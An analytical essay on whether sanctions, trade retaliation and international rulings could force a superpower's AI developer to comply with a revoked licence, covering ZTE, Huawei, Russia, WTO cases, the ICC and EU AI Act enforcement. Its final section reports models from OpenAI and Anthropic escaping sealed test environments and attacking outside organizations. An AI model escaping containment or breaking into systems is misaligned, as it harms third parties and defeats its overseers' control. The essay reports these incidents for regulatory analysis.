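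In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) reviewed the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition and accepted five. He found that force had settled 18, eight showed no evidence that the target had given way, six were not really economic sanctions, and three were unclear. Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of the original researchers, disputed his count, and he defended it in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. Much of their disagreement was over whether sanctions deserve credit when military force was also involved. Pape's strict standard suits an AI regime better, since its members could not realistically invade the United States or China to enforce a revocation.

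Both counts focus on sanctions that governments imposed, so they miss many threats that worked. *Threat and imposition of economic sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers 1,412 cases, including 567 in which the threat was never carried out. The target gave in at least partly in 27 per cent of all cases, and the success rate rises to 41 per cent if negotiated settlements are included. About 45 per cent of these successes came before any sanctions were imposed. A regime might therefore get results from its power of revocation without using it, as long as developers believed it would.

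Penalties on a single company may do worse than these averages. The Washington think tank CNAS (2019) reported that academic studies found success rates of about 40 per cent for conventional trade and financial sanctions, but about 20 per cent for most targeted ones.

Great powers are rarely the targets of sanctions. In all but 16 of the 204 cases that Hufbauer and colleagues studied, the sanctioning side had the larger economy, and in 80 per cent its economy was more than ten times as large. But sanctions were no more likely to fail when the ratio was below ten. They still succeeded about a third of the time, often because the sanctioning state controlled finance or an important commodity. During the Suez crisis of 1956, the United States threatened to deny Britain the credit it needed to support the pound, and Britain withdrew its troops from Egypt. Britain's nuclear weapons and UN Security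 Council veto could not protect its currency.

Morgan and colleagues' data seem to include many more superpower cases. The United States is the most frequent target, with 103 cases, and China has about 45. But nearly half of all the cases are trade disputes, and Japan is the second most frequent target, so many of the American cases were probably about tariffs and quotas. A government can give way on steel or beef without losing much, but it may believe that a frontier model will decide its place in the world.

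Britain in 1956 was also an American ally, which made it easier to coerce. Hufbauer and colleagues report that sanctions succeeded in 46 per cent of cases where relations had been cordial and 19 per cent where they had been hostile. Most of the few successes against adversaries also involved military force or the threat of it. The political scientist Daniel Drezner explained this pattern in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999). Governments that expect to clash again are quicker to sanction each other, because they worry less about damaging the relationship. They also concede less, because giving way now would weaken them in the next dispute. Allies concede more, but governments are reluctant to sanction them.

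Drezner's finding counts against the view that only a rival superpower can enforce the rules. Beijing would be more willing than most governments to punish an American developer, but Washington would be especially reluctant to be seen giving in to Beijing. Washington could more easily accept a demand from the Netherlands or Japan, but those governments have more to lose by making one.

### Three results to keep apart

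A success rate combines several outcomes that matter separately for revocation. A penalty can hurt a company badly without changing what it does, and the enforcer can drop the penalty whether or not the company has complied. The most relevant recent cases differed widely on these points.

| Penalty | Did it hurt? | Did the target change its conduct? | Did the enforcer keep it in place? |
|---|---|---|---|
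| US supply ban on ZTE, 2018 | Severely | Yes, on American terms | No, it lasted three months |
| US restrictions on Huawei, from 2019 | Severely for about two years | Not clearly | Yes |
| Western sanctions on Russia, from 2022 | Less than forecast at first, more later | No | Largely |
| Chinese rare-earth controls, 2025 | Yes, within weeks | Partly: Washington suspended some measures | Partly |
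| US chip controls on China, from 2022 | Yes, by limiting computing power | No | Loosened in 2025, tightened in November 2026 |

### ZTE and Huawei

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally sending American technology to Iran. The US Commerce Department then found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees responsible. On 15 April 2018 the department banned American companies from supplying ZTE for seven years. ZTE could not make its products without American chips and software, and on 9 May it announced that its main operations had stopped.

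Trump and Xi had spoken by phone the day before. On 13 May Trump wrote that they were working together to get ZTE "back into business, fast", and he later linked the case to the trade deal he was negotiating with China. In June ZTE agreed to pay a $1 billion fine, put another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and accept US-chosen compliance monitors for ten years. The department lifted the ban on 13 July. The Senate had voted to restore the ban as part of a bill, but Congress dropped the provision from the final version.

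Cutting off supplies forced ZTE, a large company backed by a superpower, to accept foreign supervision within two months. But Trump promised relief before ZTE had agreed to the new terms, partly for reasons unrelated to its offence. If ZTE had held out, it might have got back into business on easier terms.

Huawei, a much larger Chinese company in the same industry, had more time to prepare. The United States put it on its export blacklist in May 2019. But Huawei had stockpiled components, and its revenue rose to 891 billion yuan in 2020. The United States then extended the restrictions to chips that foreign factories made with American tools, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020. Huawei's revenue fell by 29 per cent to 637 billion yuan in 2021. The company sold its budget phone brand, Honor, and spent heavily on replacing foreign technology. In August 2023 it released a phone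 with an advanced processor made in China by SMIC. By 2025 its revenue was back to about 880 billion yuan, close to its peak.

Huawei absorbed one of the harshest penalties a government has ever imposed on a single firm, and pessimists can fairly cite it. It had a huge home market and a government determined to keep it alive, and an American or Chinese AI developer would probably have both. However, Huawei's revenue recovered much faster than its technology. *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (Phillips-Robins, 2025) reported that Nvidia's H200, an AI chip released in March 2024, was about 30 per cent more powerful than Huawei's best. Huawei did not expect to match it until late 2027. A company that sells phones and network equipment can survive a delay of more than three years, but a frontier AI developer would probably lose its lead.

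A delay like that might be useful to an AI regime even if the developer never complied, but it would come later if the developer had a stockpile of chips.

Huawei also had no clear way to satisfy Washington. American officials accused it of breaking sanctions on Iran and stealing trade secrets, but they also regarded its technology as a security threat in itself. Paying a fine or replacing its board would not have removed that concern, so Huawei had much more reason to find other suppliers than to concede. An AI regime would need to tell a developer exactly how to get its licence back.

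### Sanctions on Russia

Russia is the strongest state to face broad sanctions in recent decades. After it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and others froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, cut several large banks off from SWIFT and restricted exports of advanced technology. In April the IMF forecast that the Russian economy would shrink by 8.5 per cent that year. It shrank by 1 to 2 per cent, then grew by about 4 per cent in both 2023 and 2024. High energy prices helped at first, China and India bought oil that Europe no longer bought, and military spending kept factories busy.

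Even so, Russia's growth in 2022 was about 4 percentage points below the 2.8 per cent the IMF had forecast before the invasion, though the war itself caused some of the shortfall. Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions combining trade and financial measures had cost their targets 2.9 per cent of national income on average. Russia may therefore have lost more than a typical target in the first year, but it continued the war.

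The economic damage also built up over time. Gazprom, the state gas company, reported a loss of 629 billion roubles for 2023. Inflation climbed, the central bank raised its interest rate to 21 per cent in October 2024, and growth slowed to about 1 per cent in 2025. These problems might eventually have influenced a government deciding whether to continue a long war, but they would have come too late to stop a training run that takes months.

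Russia also retaliated, cutting most of its pipeline gas to Europe. In August 2022 the European benchmark price passed €300 per megawatt-hour, more than ten times its usual level. European governments spent hundreds of billions of euros protecting households and businesses, but they kept the sanctions and found other suppliers. This is the best evidence that enforcers don't always give in when a great power hits back. But European governments saw the invasion as a threat to their own security, and they had American support. If they were punishing an American developer, they would not have that support, and the danger would probably be less obvious to the public.

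### China's rare-earth controls

China makes most of the world's rare-earth magnets, which go into electric motors, missiles and computer drives. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced steep new tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth elements and the magnets that contain them. In May its magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford had to shut a Chicago car factory for a week. The two governments reached a deal in June, and Washington let American companies sell chip-design software to China again. In July Washington reversed a ban on selling China the H20, a weaker Nvidia AI chip. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the reversal was part of the bargain over magnets.

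The dispute escalated again on 29 September 2025, when the United States extended its export blacklist to any company at least half owned by a company on the list. On 9 October China announced controls on five more elements and on foreign products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. It also said it would review case by case any exports for advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) notes that the October package also covered lithium battery technology and some industrial diamonds.

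Trump threatened to add a 100 per cent tariff. But when he met Xi in South Korea on 30 October, the two sides agreed to suspend China's October controls and the American ownership rule for a year. China's April licensing system stayed in place, as did the main American controls on AI chips.

The United States had suspended a rule meant to make its own export controls work because China could hurt it in return. If the United States will do this, smaller states can hardly expect to do better. The episode can also be read as China successfully punishing the United States, which supports the view that only a rival superpower can enforce the rules. Both readings are fair, but China also made concessions, and neither side changed its basic policy on AI.

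Retaliation of this kind also becomes less effective with use. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, an American rare-earth company, and guaranteed it a minimum price. But new mines and magnet factories take years to build, so China will keep its hold on supply for some time. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) says that China still produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal used in chips and military equipment.

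### The dispute over AI chips in 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) describes how the second Trump administration then loosened the controls. In August 2025 the administration let Nvidia and AMD sell some chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December it approved sales of the more powerful H200 for a 25 per cent share, and in January 2026 it replaced a general presumption against such sales with case-by-case review. Phillips-Robins observed that Trump seemed to have received nothing from China for the H200 decision. Nvidia's lobbying and the prospect of revenue played a part in the loosening, and fear of retaliation may have too.

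When the strongest enforcer sells exemptions, other countries have less reason to keep enforcing. Bauerle Danzman points out that nearly 30 per cent of ASML's sales go to Chinese customers, and asks why the Dutch or Japanese would keep giving up business for a policy that Washington itself was undermining.

China then turned down much of what Washington had offered. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* reports that by May 2026 apparently no H200 chips had reached China, because Beijing had restricted purchases. Chinese developers wanted the chips, but their government wanted to preserve demand for Huawei's and was willing to make its own AI companies bear part of the loss that the American controls were supposed to cause. A foreign threat to withhold chips may frighten the developers, but it puts little pressure on a government that is willing to restrict their purchases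 itself.

Washington became stricter in October, when it ordered civilian federal agencies to stop using Chinese AI products, an order China's commerce ministry called discriminatory (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). The truce still held. On 9 November China extended its side of the truce to 10 January 2027, including its suspension of measures against 27 American companies (AsiaOne, *China extends US trade truce by 2 months*, 2026). The United States also kept its ownership rule on hold (Ma, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, 2026).

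A week later, as Trump left for Asia to meet Xi, the Commerce Department restricted China's access to American chips in foreign data centres. Companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil now need American licences to obtain the most advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies must also identify their users. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented foreign data centres and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. Strict enforcement could therefore threaten almost 40 per cent of the total.

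China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). But on 24 November it extended its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, although it could have retaliated by letting the suspension lapse. The Straits Times suggests that Xi wanted stable relations before a Communist Party congress in 2027, and that Beijing was waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that China kept "a re-escalation switch" in case the next American measure went further.

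So far, the United States has tightened a penalty on a rival superpower's AI industry without suffering for it. But the rule was only weeks old at the start of December, and a cautious official might still enforce it gently to avoid trouble. The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, shows some sign of this. The Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, but the Treasury Secretary complained that Commerce was late to restrict the company's supplies. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). An AI regime could delay a penalty in the same way after its inspectors had proved a breach.

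### Penalties against the United States

Most of these measures were American, and all were national decisions, even when allies coordinated them, as they did against Russia. None shows how the United States would respond if an international body ordered a penalty against one of its companies. A finding by such a body might make a penalty easier to accept by making it look less like an attack by a rival. It might equally provoke a government that dislikes taking orders from abroad. Washington has already threatened the European Union for enforcing its laws against American technology companies.

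Sanctions generally seem to work better when states impose them together. Morgan and colleagues found that 51 per cent of multilateral sanctions succeeded, compared with 31 per cent of unilateral ones. Part of the difference may arise because states find it easier to form a coalition against a weak or unpopular target.

The closest precedent for a coalition against the United States is the Arab oil embargo. In October 1973 Arab producers stopped selling oil to the United States because it was arming Israel during its war with Egypt and Syria. World oil prices roughly quadrupled within months. The United States pressed Israel to pull back some troops, and the producers lifted the embargo in March 1974, although Israel still held most of the land it had captured in 1967. Hufbauer and colleagues scored the case 9, just enough to count as a success.

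The embargo suggests that smaller states can win a limited concession from a superpower if they control something it urgently needs. However, the embargoing states were not enforcing a rule that the United States had accepted, and they wanted it to press an ally rather than give up its own technology. In 1975, Congress created a strategic petroleum reserve to make the country less vulnerable to another embargo.

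## What happened when international bodies ruled against great powers

If members of an AI regime penalized an American or Chinese developer, they would be enforcing rules that the developer's government had accepted, after an international body had found a breach, unlike the Arab oil producers. International bodies have ruled against great powers over trade, territory, the use of force and pollution. The great powers defied many but not all of these rulings.

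### Three trade rulings against the United States

The World Trade Organization (WTO) hears its members' complaints against each other. A panel of experts decides each case, and until 2019 the loser could appeal to a standing Appellate Body. The WTO cannot fine anyone, but if the losing country keeps the offending measure, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. Arbitrators limit the retaliation to the value of the trade the winner is losing.

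Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state of fewer than 100,000 people that licensed online casinos, won most of a World Trade Organization case against the United States in 2005. The United States had promised to open its market in recreational services, but it was prosecuting foreign companies that took bets from Americans. Antigua asked for permission to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year, more than three times the size of its economy. In 2007 the arbitrator allowed $21 million a year, according to the US trade representative's office.

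Antigua had argued that blocking American services would barely affect the United States but would badly hurt Antigua itself, as ASIL's *The WTO Gambling Dispute* explains. The arbitrator therefore let it retaliate by suspending American intellectual property rights, so that it could, for instance, license a website to sell American films without paying the studios. Wohl, a US trade commission analyst, thought in *The Antigua-United States* that this remedy might give small countries more leverage but could be difficult and costly to run.

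In January 2013 Antigua got formal permission to retaliate, and American officials called the plan piracy. It had still not retaliated in 2017, when its ambassador told the WTO that Antigua's losses had passed $200 million. IP-Watch (2017) reports that Antigua had turned down an American offer of about $2 million, roughly five weeks' worth of the authorized retaliation.

Brazil complained to the WTO about American cotton subsidies in 2002 and won, and in November 2009 the WTO authorized it to retaliate by up to $800 million a year, according to IATP, an American farm policy institute. Brazil published a list of American goods that would face higher tariffs and threatened to suspend patents too. Days before the tariffs were due, the United States agreed to pay $147 million a year to support Brazil's cotton growers. Good Authority, a political science site, describes this as paying to continue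 subsidizing American farmers.

The payments stopped in 2013, and the United States and Brazil reached a final settlement a year later. The United States paid another $300 million and tightened the terms of its export credit guarantees. In return, Brazil promised not to bring new cases against American cotton support while the 2014 farm law was in force, according to the Congressional Research Service.

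The United States withdrew its steel tariffs in 2003, after the WTO ruled against them and the European Union prepared to retaliate. President George W. Bush had imposed the tariffs, of up to 30 per cent, in March 2002 for three years. By June the EU had adopted a regulation that would put extra duties on $2.243 billion of American exports, starting automatically five days after a WTO ruling against the tariffs, according to an EU statement in Scoop's *EU welcomes termination of US steel safeguard*. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled on 10 November 2003, and the duties were due in mid-December. Bush ended the tariffs on 4 December.

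The Europeans had chosen products for their duties, such as oranges and pyjamas, to hurt swing states that Bush hoped to win in 2004. His trade representative, Robert Zoellick, told The Washington Times (2003) that politics had played no part in the decision to end the steel tariffs. Bush (2003), in his *Statement on the Decision To Terminate Temporary Safeguards*, described the tariffs as temporary help that had given steelmakers a chance to adjust. But he ended them more than a year early, less than two weeks before the European duties would have begun.

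| Complainant and subject | Available retaliation | Length of dispute | American response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antigua, gambling | $21 million a year | Since 2003 | Kept its laws and offered about $2 million |
| Brazil, cotton | About $800 million a year | 2002 to 2014 | Paid, and changed some of its support |
| European Union, steel | Extra duties on $2.2 billion of exports | 2002 to 2003 | Withdrew the tariffs |

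The United States conceded more to larger complainants, but the cases also differed in how hard it was to comply. Bush could end the steel tariffs on his own, whereas only Congress could change the law behind the cotton subsidies, and the gambling case involved criminal law and the laws of individual states. American manufacturers that used steel had also lobbied against the tariffs, which raised their costs.

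The gambling dispute is a cleaner comparison. In 2007 the United States moved to withdraw its promise to open its gambling market, which required it to negotiate compensation with affected members. It agreed to open other service markets further for the European Union, Japan and Canada, but reached no agreement with Antigua, which had brought the case.

The WTO limits each member's retaliation to the amount it lost, which would be a poor model for an AI regime. Suppose a forbidden training run is worth 30 units to a superpower and harms five other members by 5 units each. If all five retaliated up to the limit, the superpower would lose 25 units and still come out 5 units ahead. WTO remedies also don't cover past harm. American steelmakers kept the benefit of 21 months of protection, and a developer could finish a training run in far less time.

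### How the United States disabled the appeals body

WTO members appoint the Appellate Body's seven judges by consensus, so any member can block an appointment. The Obama administration blocked one judge's reappointment in 2016, and the Trump administration then blocked all appointments. Each appeal needs three judges, so the body could no longer take new cases after two of the last three finished their terms in December 2019. Howse points out in *Unappealable but not Unappealing* that the Biden administration did not reverse the policy.

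A country that loses before a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel can now keep the ruling from becoming binding by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no judges. The United States did this in February 2026 after losing a case about its clean-energy tax credits (Kanth, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, 2026). On 24 November, 132 members proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies, and the United States refused again. It argues that the judges invented obligations that members never agreed to, and it counts 56 examples between 2000 and 2019 (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026).

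President Trump imposed new steel tariffs in 2018, citing national security. This time the European Union did not wait for a WTO ruling before retaliating. Within months it put duties on American motorcycles, whiskey and jeans, which it suspended after Washington agreed in 2021 to exempt a quota of European steel from the tariffs. WTO panels ruled against the tariffs in December 2022, but the United States rejected the rulings and kept the tariffs. It also appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the case, so the rulings did not become binding.

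Some members, including China and the European Union, have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves. The United States has not joined them.

An AI regime could avoid part of this problem by letting its judges stay in office until members choose successors, and by keeping a revocation in force during an appeal. A superpower would then have to leave the regime openly to escape a ruling, rather than gradually depriving it of judges, though it might still prefer to leave.

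### Nicaragua and the South China Sea

In 1984 Nicaragua complained to the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, that the United States had mined its harbours and was arming the Contra rebels. The United States denied that the court had jurisdiction. When the judges disagreed, it stopped taking part in the case and later withdrew its general consent to the court's jurisdiction. In June 1986 the court ruled that the United States had violated international law, must stop, and owed Nicaragua reparations. Only the Security Council could have enforced the judgment, and the United States vetoed a resolution there. The General Assembly called for compliance by 94 votes to 3. Congress approved $100 million for the Contras the same year.

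In 2013 the Philippines took China to arbitration under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which both countries had ratified. China refused to take part. In July 2016 the tribunal rejected China's claim to historic rights over most of the South China Sea. It also found that China had violated Philippine rights by building on Mischief Reef and by keeping Filipino fishermen away from Scarborough Shoal. The convention provides no penalty for ignoring a ruling. China called the ruling null and void, kept its base on the reef, and in 2025 declared a nature reserve at the shoal.

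Both winners later stopped pressing their cases, at least for a time. Rodrigo Duterte, who became president of the Philippines just before the award, set it aside and returned from Beijing that October with promises of $24 billion in loans and investment. China let Filipino fishermen back to the shoal for a while. In Nicaragua, a new government that wanted American aid dropped the claim for reparations in 1991.

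A great power can outlast a ruling by waiting for a friendlier government to take office in the complainant's country, or it can pay the complainant to drop the case, as the United States did with Brazil. Both tactics would be harder to use in an AI regime whose own inspectors could continue a case after the complainant gave up.

### American sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The United States has gone further against the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for war crimes and similar offences. The United States, China and Russia are not among its 125 members, but the court claims jurisdiction over crimes on its members' territory, whoever commits them. In 2020 its judges allowed an investigation of alleged crimes in Afghanistan, a member, including those by American troops. The first Trump administration sanctioned the prosecutor. The Biden administration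 lifted those sanctions in 2021, and a few months later a new prosecutor set aside the American part of the inquiry, citing limited resources.

In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. Trump responded in February 2025 with an executive order that his administration has since used to sanction the court's prosecutors and several judges. In August 2026 the administration sanctioned the court's president, Tomoko Akane of Japan, shutting her out of the American financial system, according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions ICC president, senior lawyer* (2026).

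On 9 October the administration sanctioned the court itself. Quell (2026) reports in *'Piece by piece'* that the measures cut it off from dollars and from American banks and technology companies, which have six months to end their dealings with it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the aim was "crippling its ability to operate against us".

In November the court's judges formally closed the line of inquiry into American troops. The closure is hard to credit to the sanctions. The inquiry had been dormant since 2021, and the judges said prosecutors had not shown that they could investigate effectively, according to The Express Tribune's *Judges close part of ICC Afghanistan investigations* (2026). The prosecutors have appealed.

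American allies have protested but have been cautious about doing more. Eight governments, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, issued a joint objection to the October sanctions. The European Union has a "blocking statute" that can forbid European companies from obeying foreign sanctions. The Dutch foreign minister called it the "nuclear option". In early November, Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, was still urging the European Commission to activate it for the court. The Commission activated the statute for trade with Iran in 2018, but most large European companies left Iran anyway.

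On 7 December the ICC's members unanimously created a group of up to 11 states to seek relief from US sanctions before they take effect on 7 April. The members did not adopt American demands to limit the court's power to investigate political and military leaders, according to The Express Tribune's *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* (2026).

An AI regime's inspectors could face the same treatment, and they would probably need American chips and cloud services to test models. The United States objects to the ICC mainly because it never accepted the court's jurisdiction, an objection it could not make to an AI treaty it had ratified. But it disabled the WTO's Appellate Body even though it had joined the WTO.

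The ICC dispute also counts against relying on a rival superpower to support sanctions. Meduza's *Putin, Trump, and Xi warn International Criminal Court against ‘abusing its jurisdiction’* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin, whom the court has wanted since 2023, jointly demanded that it "not abuse its jurisdiction". China sided with the United States instead of leaving it to quarrel with the court and its own allies, because Chinese leaders also prefer a court that cannot prosecute them. Beijing might want an American developer punished and still oppose giving an AI body the power to do it, because the body could later use that power against a Chinese developer.

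### Russia and the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol required industrialized countries to stop making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that destroy the ozone layer, by the start of 1996. In 1995 Russia told the other members that it would miss the deadline and asked for several more years. Its economy had collapsed, and its chemical companies could not pay to convert their plants.

In December 1995, the members of the Montreal Protocol decided that Russia could continue supplying CFCs to some other former Soviet states but should not export them elsewhere. They also supported international funding for Russia's phase-out, on condition that it reported its progress. The other members adopted the export limits over Russia's objection and could apply them at their own borders.

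The Global Environment Facility, a fund for environmental projects, helped Russian companies switch to other chemicals. Western governments and Japan then paid to close the seven remaining plants. Russia shut them in December 2000, which brought it into compliance with the treaty after five years of violations.

This result supports the managerial school of Chayes and Chayes. Russia's nuclear weapons and Security Council veto did not help it sell CFCs to countries that refused to import them. But Russia gained no strategic advantage from CFCs, and other countries were already using substitutes. A superpower that let its developer exceed a training limit to get ahead would have a much stronger reason to continue.

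### The money-laundering blacklist

The Financial Action Task Force, whose ratings Trager and colleagues take as a model, has about 40 members and sets standards against money laundering. It keeps a grey list of countries that have promised to fix weaknesses and a blacklist of those it considers most dangerous. Governments order extra checks on blacklisted countries, and banks become wary of customers in any country on either list. Economists at the IMF estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of national income.

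The Financial Action Task Force can get fairly strong states to change their rules by listing them. Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates both tightened their rules and got off the grey list in 2024. At the end of 2025, the blacklist consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

The task force has put Russia on neither list. It suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine, which kept Russia out of meetings, but it did not tell banks to treat the country as high-risk. Ukraine repeatedly asked the task force to blacklist Russia, but the task force decides by consensus and its members include China and India. Russia reportedly warned India that energy and defence deals would suffer if India did not help. Friendly members protected Russia much as they had protected Stone's well-connected borrowers at the IMF.

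In 2016 the Financial Action Task Force gave the United States its lowest grade for letting people hide who owned American companies, but the country's other grades were good enough to keep it off the task force's black and grey lists. In 2021 Congress passed a law that required most companies to report their owners to the Treasury. American banks had lobbied for the law because they were tired of having to identify companies' owners themselves. The task force raised the American grade in 2024. A year later the Treasury exempted American companies from the reporting requirement.

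### Why some of the pressure worked

In the steel, cotton and ozone disputes, the other states made narrow demands. The United States could drop a tariff or change a subsidy, and Russia could close seven plants, without losing military power or standing. But Nicaragua wanted the United States to abandon a Cold War policy, and the Philippines wanted China to give up its claim to most of the South China Sea. Revoking an AI developer's licence could involve either kind of demand. The developer's government might agree if the developer could get its licence back by deleting one model or repairing its security, but it would resist far harder if compliance meant giving up the lead in AI.

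The other states could also lawfully apply the penalty on their own. Europe did not need American consent to raise its tariffs, and it had written the increases into law more than a year before the ruling. The automatic trade restrictions that Trager and colleagues propose would work similarly. Nicaragua and the Philippines won their cases but had nothing they could withhold.

American manufacturers that used steel already wanted the tariffs gone. By threatening duties on American oranges and clothing, Europe gave industries with no interest in steel a reason to oppose the tariffs too. Members of an AI regime could likewise respond to a breach with duties on American crops or aircraft, an option most AI proposals lack. This would avoid cutting their own businesses off from American models and give farmers a reason to lobby against protecting the developer. An administration that considered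 AI vital to national security might still compensate the farmers, as the first Trump administration did when China put tariffs on American soybeans in 2018.

In the ozone case, donors paid Russia to end its breach, whereas in the cotton case the United States paid Brazil so that it could largely continue its own. If an AI regime let a superpower compensate the complainant, the superpower might likewise continue its breach, and the rest of the world would still face the dangerous model. Paying a frontier developer to stop would cost much more than closing a few chemical plants, so members could more realistically offer easier access to chips or to their markets.

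### Disputes that never produced a ruling

Great powers keep many of the disputes they care about most away from international bodies, so the existing rulings are an unrepresentative sample. Of the Security Council's five permanent members, only the United Kingdom still accepts the International Court of Justice's general jurisdiction. China had excluded maritime boundaries and military activities from arbitration in 2006, so the Philippines had to build its case around those exclusions. After the International Court of Justice ruled in 2004 for Medellín and the other Mexican prisoners, the United States left the protocol that had allowed Mexico to sue. The steel and cotton disputes reached a ruling partly because the United States could tolerate losing them. Its record in trade disputes is therefore a poor guide to how it would treat a ruling on a technology it considers essential to its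 security.

Counting only rulings can understate how often great powers comply. Governments settle many WTO complaints before a panel rules, and a great power that quietly drops a measure at that stage isn't counted as having obeyed a judgment. But weak states often don't complain in the first place. In the WTO's first 30 years, Bangladesh was the only least developed country to bring a case, which was against India.

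An AI regime would depend less on such complaints if its inspectors could open cases themselves. The superpowers could still keep the most important cases from the inspectors by negotiating treaty exemptions for military models and government data centres.

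## European enforcement against American technology and AI companies

The United States had no vote on the European Union's AI Act, so it could not negotiate an exemption for its developers and cannot veto a penalty against them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, applies the Act to any company that offers AI models in the EU, wherever it is based. Its inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic are an early test of whether foreign regulators can enforce safety rules for frontier AI against a superpower's leading developers. As of early December 2026, the Commission had not penalized either company.

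### What the Commission can do

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include all frontier models. Its main powers, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), are to demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require the company to reduce risks, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

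*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets the Commission request a model's source code, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also require the company to switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators tried.

Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission may request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can first open a "structured dialogue", and if the company offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the case. This resembles the cooperative approach to compliance that Chayes and Chayes advocate. If the company refuses a request, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 after sending preliminary findings and hearing its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce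 or increase the fine.

The Commission can request a recall of an AI model. It can also issue an urgent order to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if it sees a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach. But that power appears in the procedural regulation and not in the articles on recalls and fines, so a company could argue that the Commission had gone beyond the Act. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer in Ireland, told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that the Commission's AI Office cannot restrict models and that fines are its strongest power. This understates the Commission's powers, but Scannell is right that it has little except fines to use against a company that ignores a request.

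The largest possible fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue in the previous financial year, or about 11 days' worth. Using the previous year's revenue favours companies that are growing fast. Based on Anthropic's 2025 revenue, a fine in 2026 could not exceed about $138 million, less than the company earned on an average day in the third quarter. A fine in 2027 could be several times larger. For Google, the maximum would be about $12 billion, based on Alphabet's 2025 revenue, most of which came from businesses other than AI.

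### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and broken into three outside organizations.

By early September the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies worldwide. News had also emerged of another incident, in which OpenAI's models targeted a German website. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the summer's hacks. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office judged these documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said in October that the office's requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor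 the use of their models.

On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which it might open in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not yet opened proceedings, restricted a model or fined either company, and opening proceedings would be only the first formal step towards a fine.

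The AI Office is also small for the job. Before the new powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that 40 people there worked on AI safety.

### Whether the Act covers testing

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development that a company does before it places a model on the market or puts it into service. This exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Both hacks began in what were meant to be closed tests, so some lawyers doubt that the Act covers them.

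The Commission told MLex that a company's internal use of a model, including the kind of testing OpenAI and Anthropic did, might count as placing it on the market. It plans to judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He thinks lawmakers would have to update the Act if the exemption covers escaped models. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, argues that the exemption ends when an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment and starts acting in the real world.

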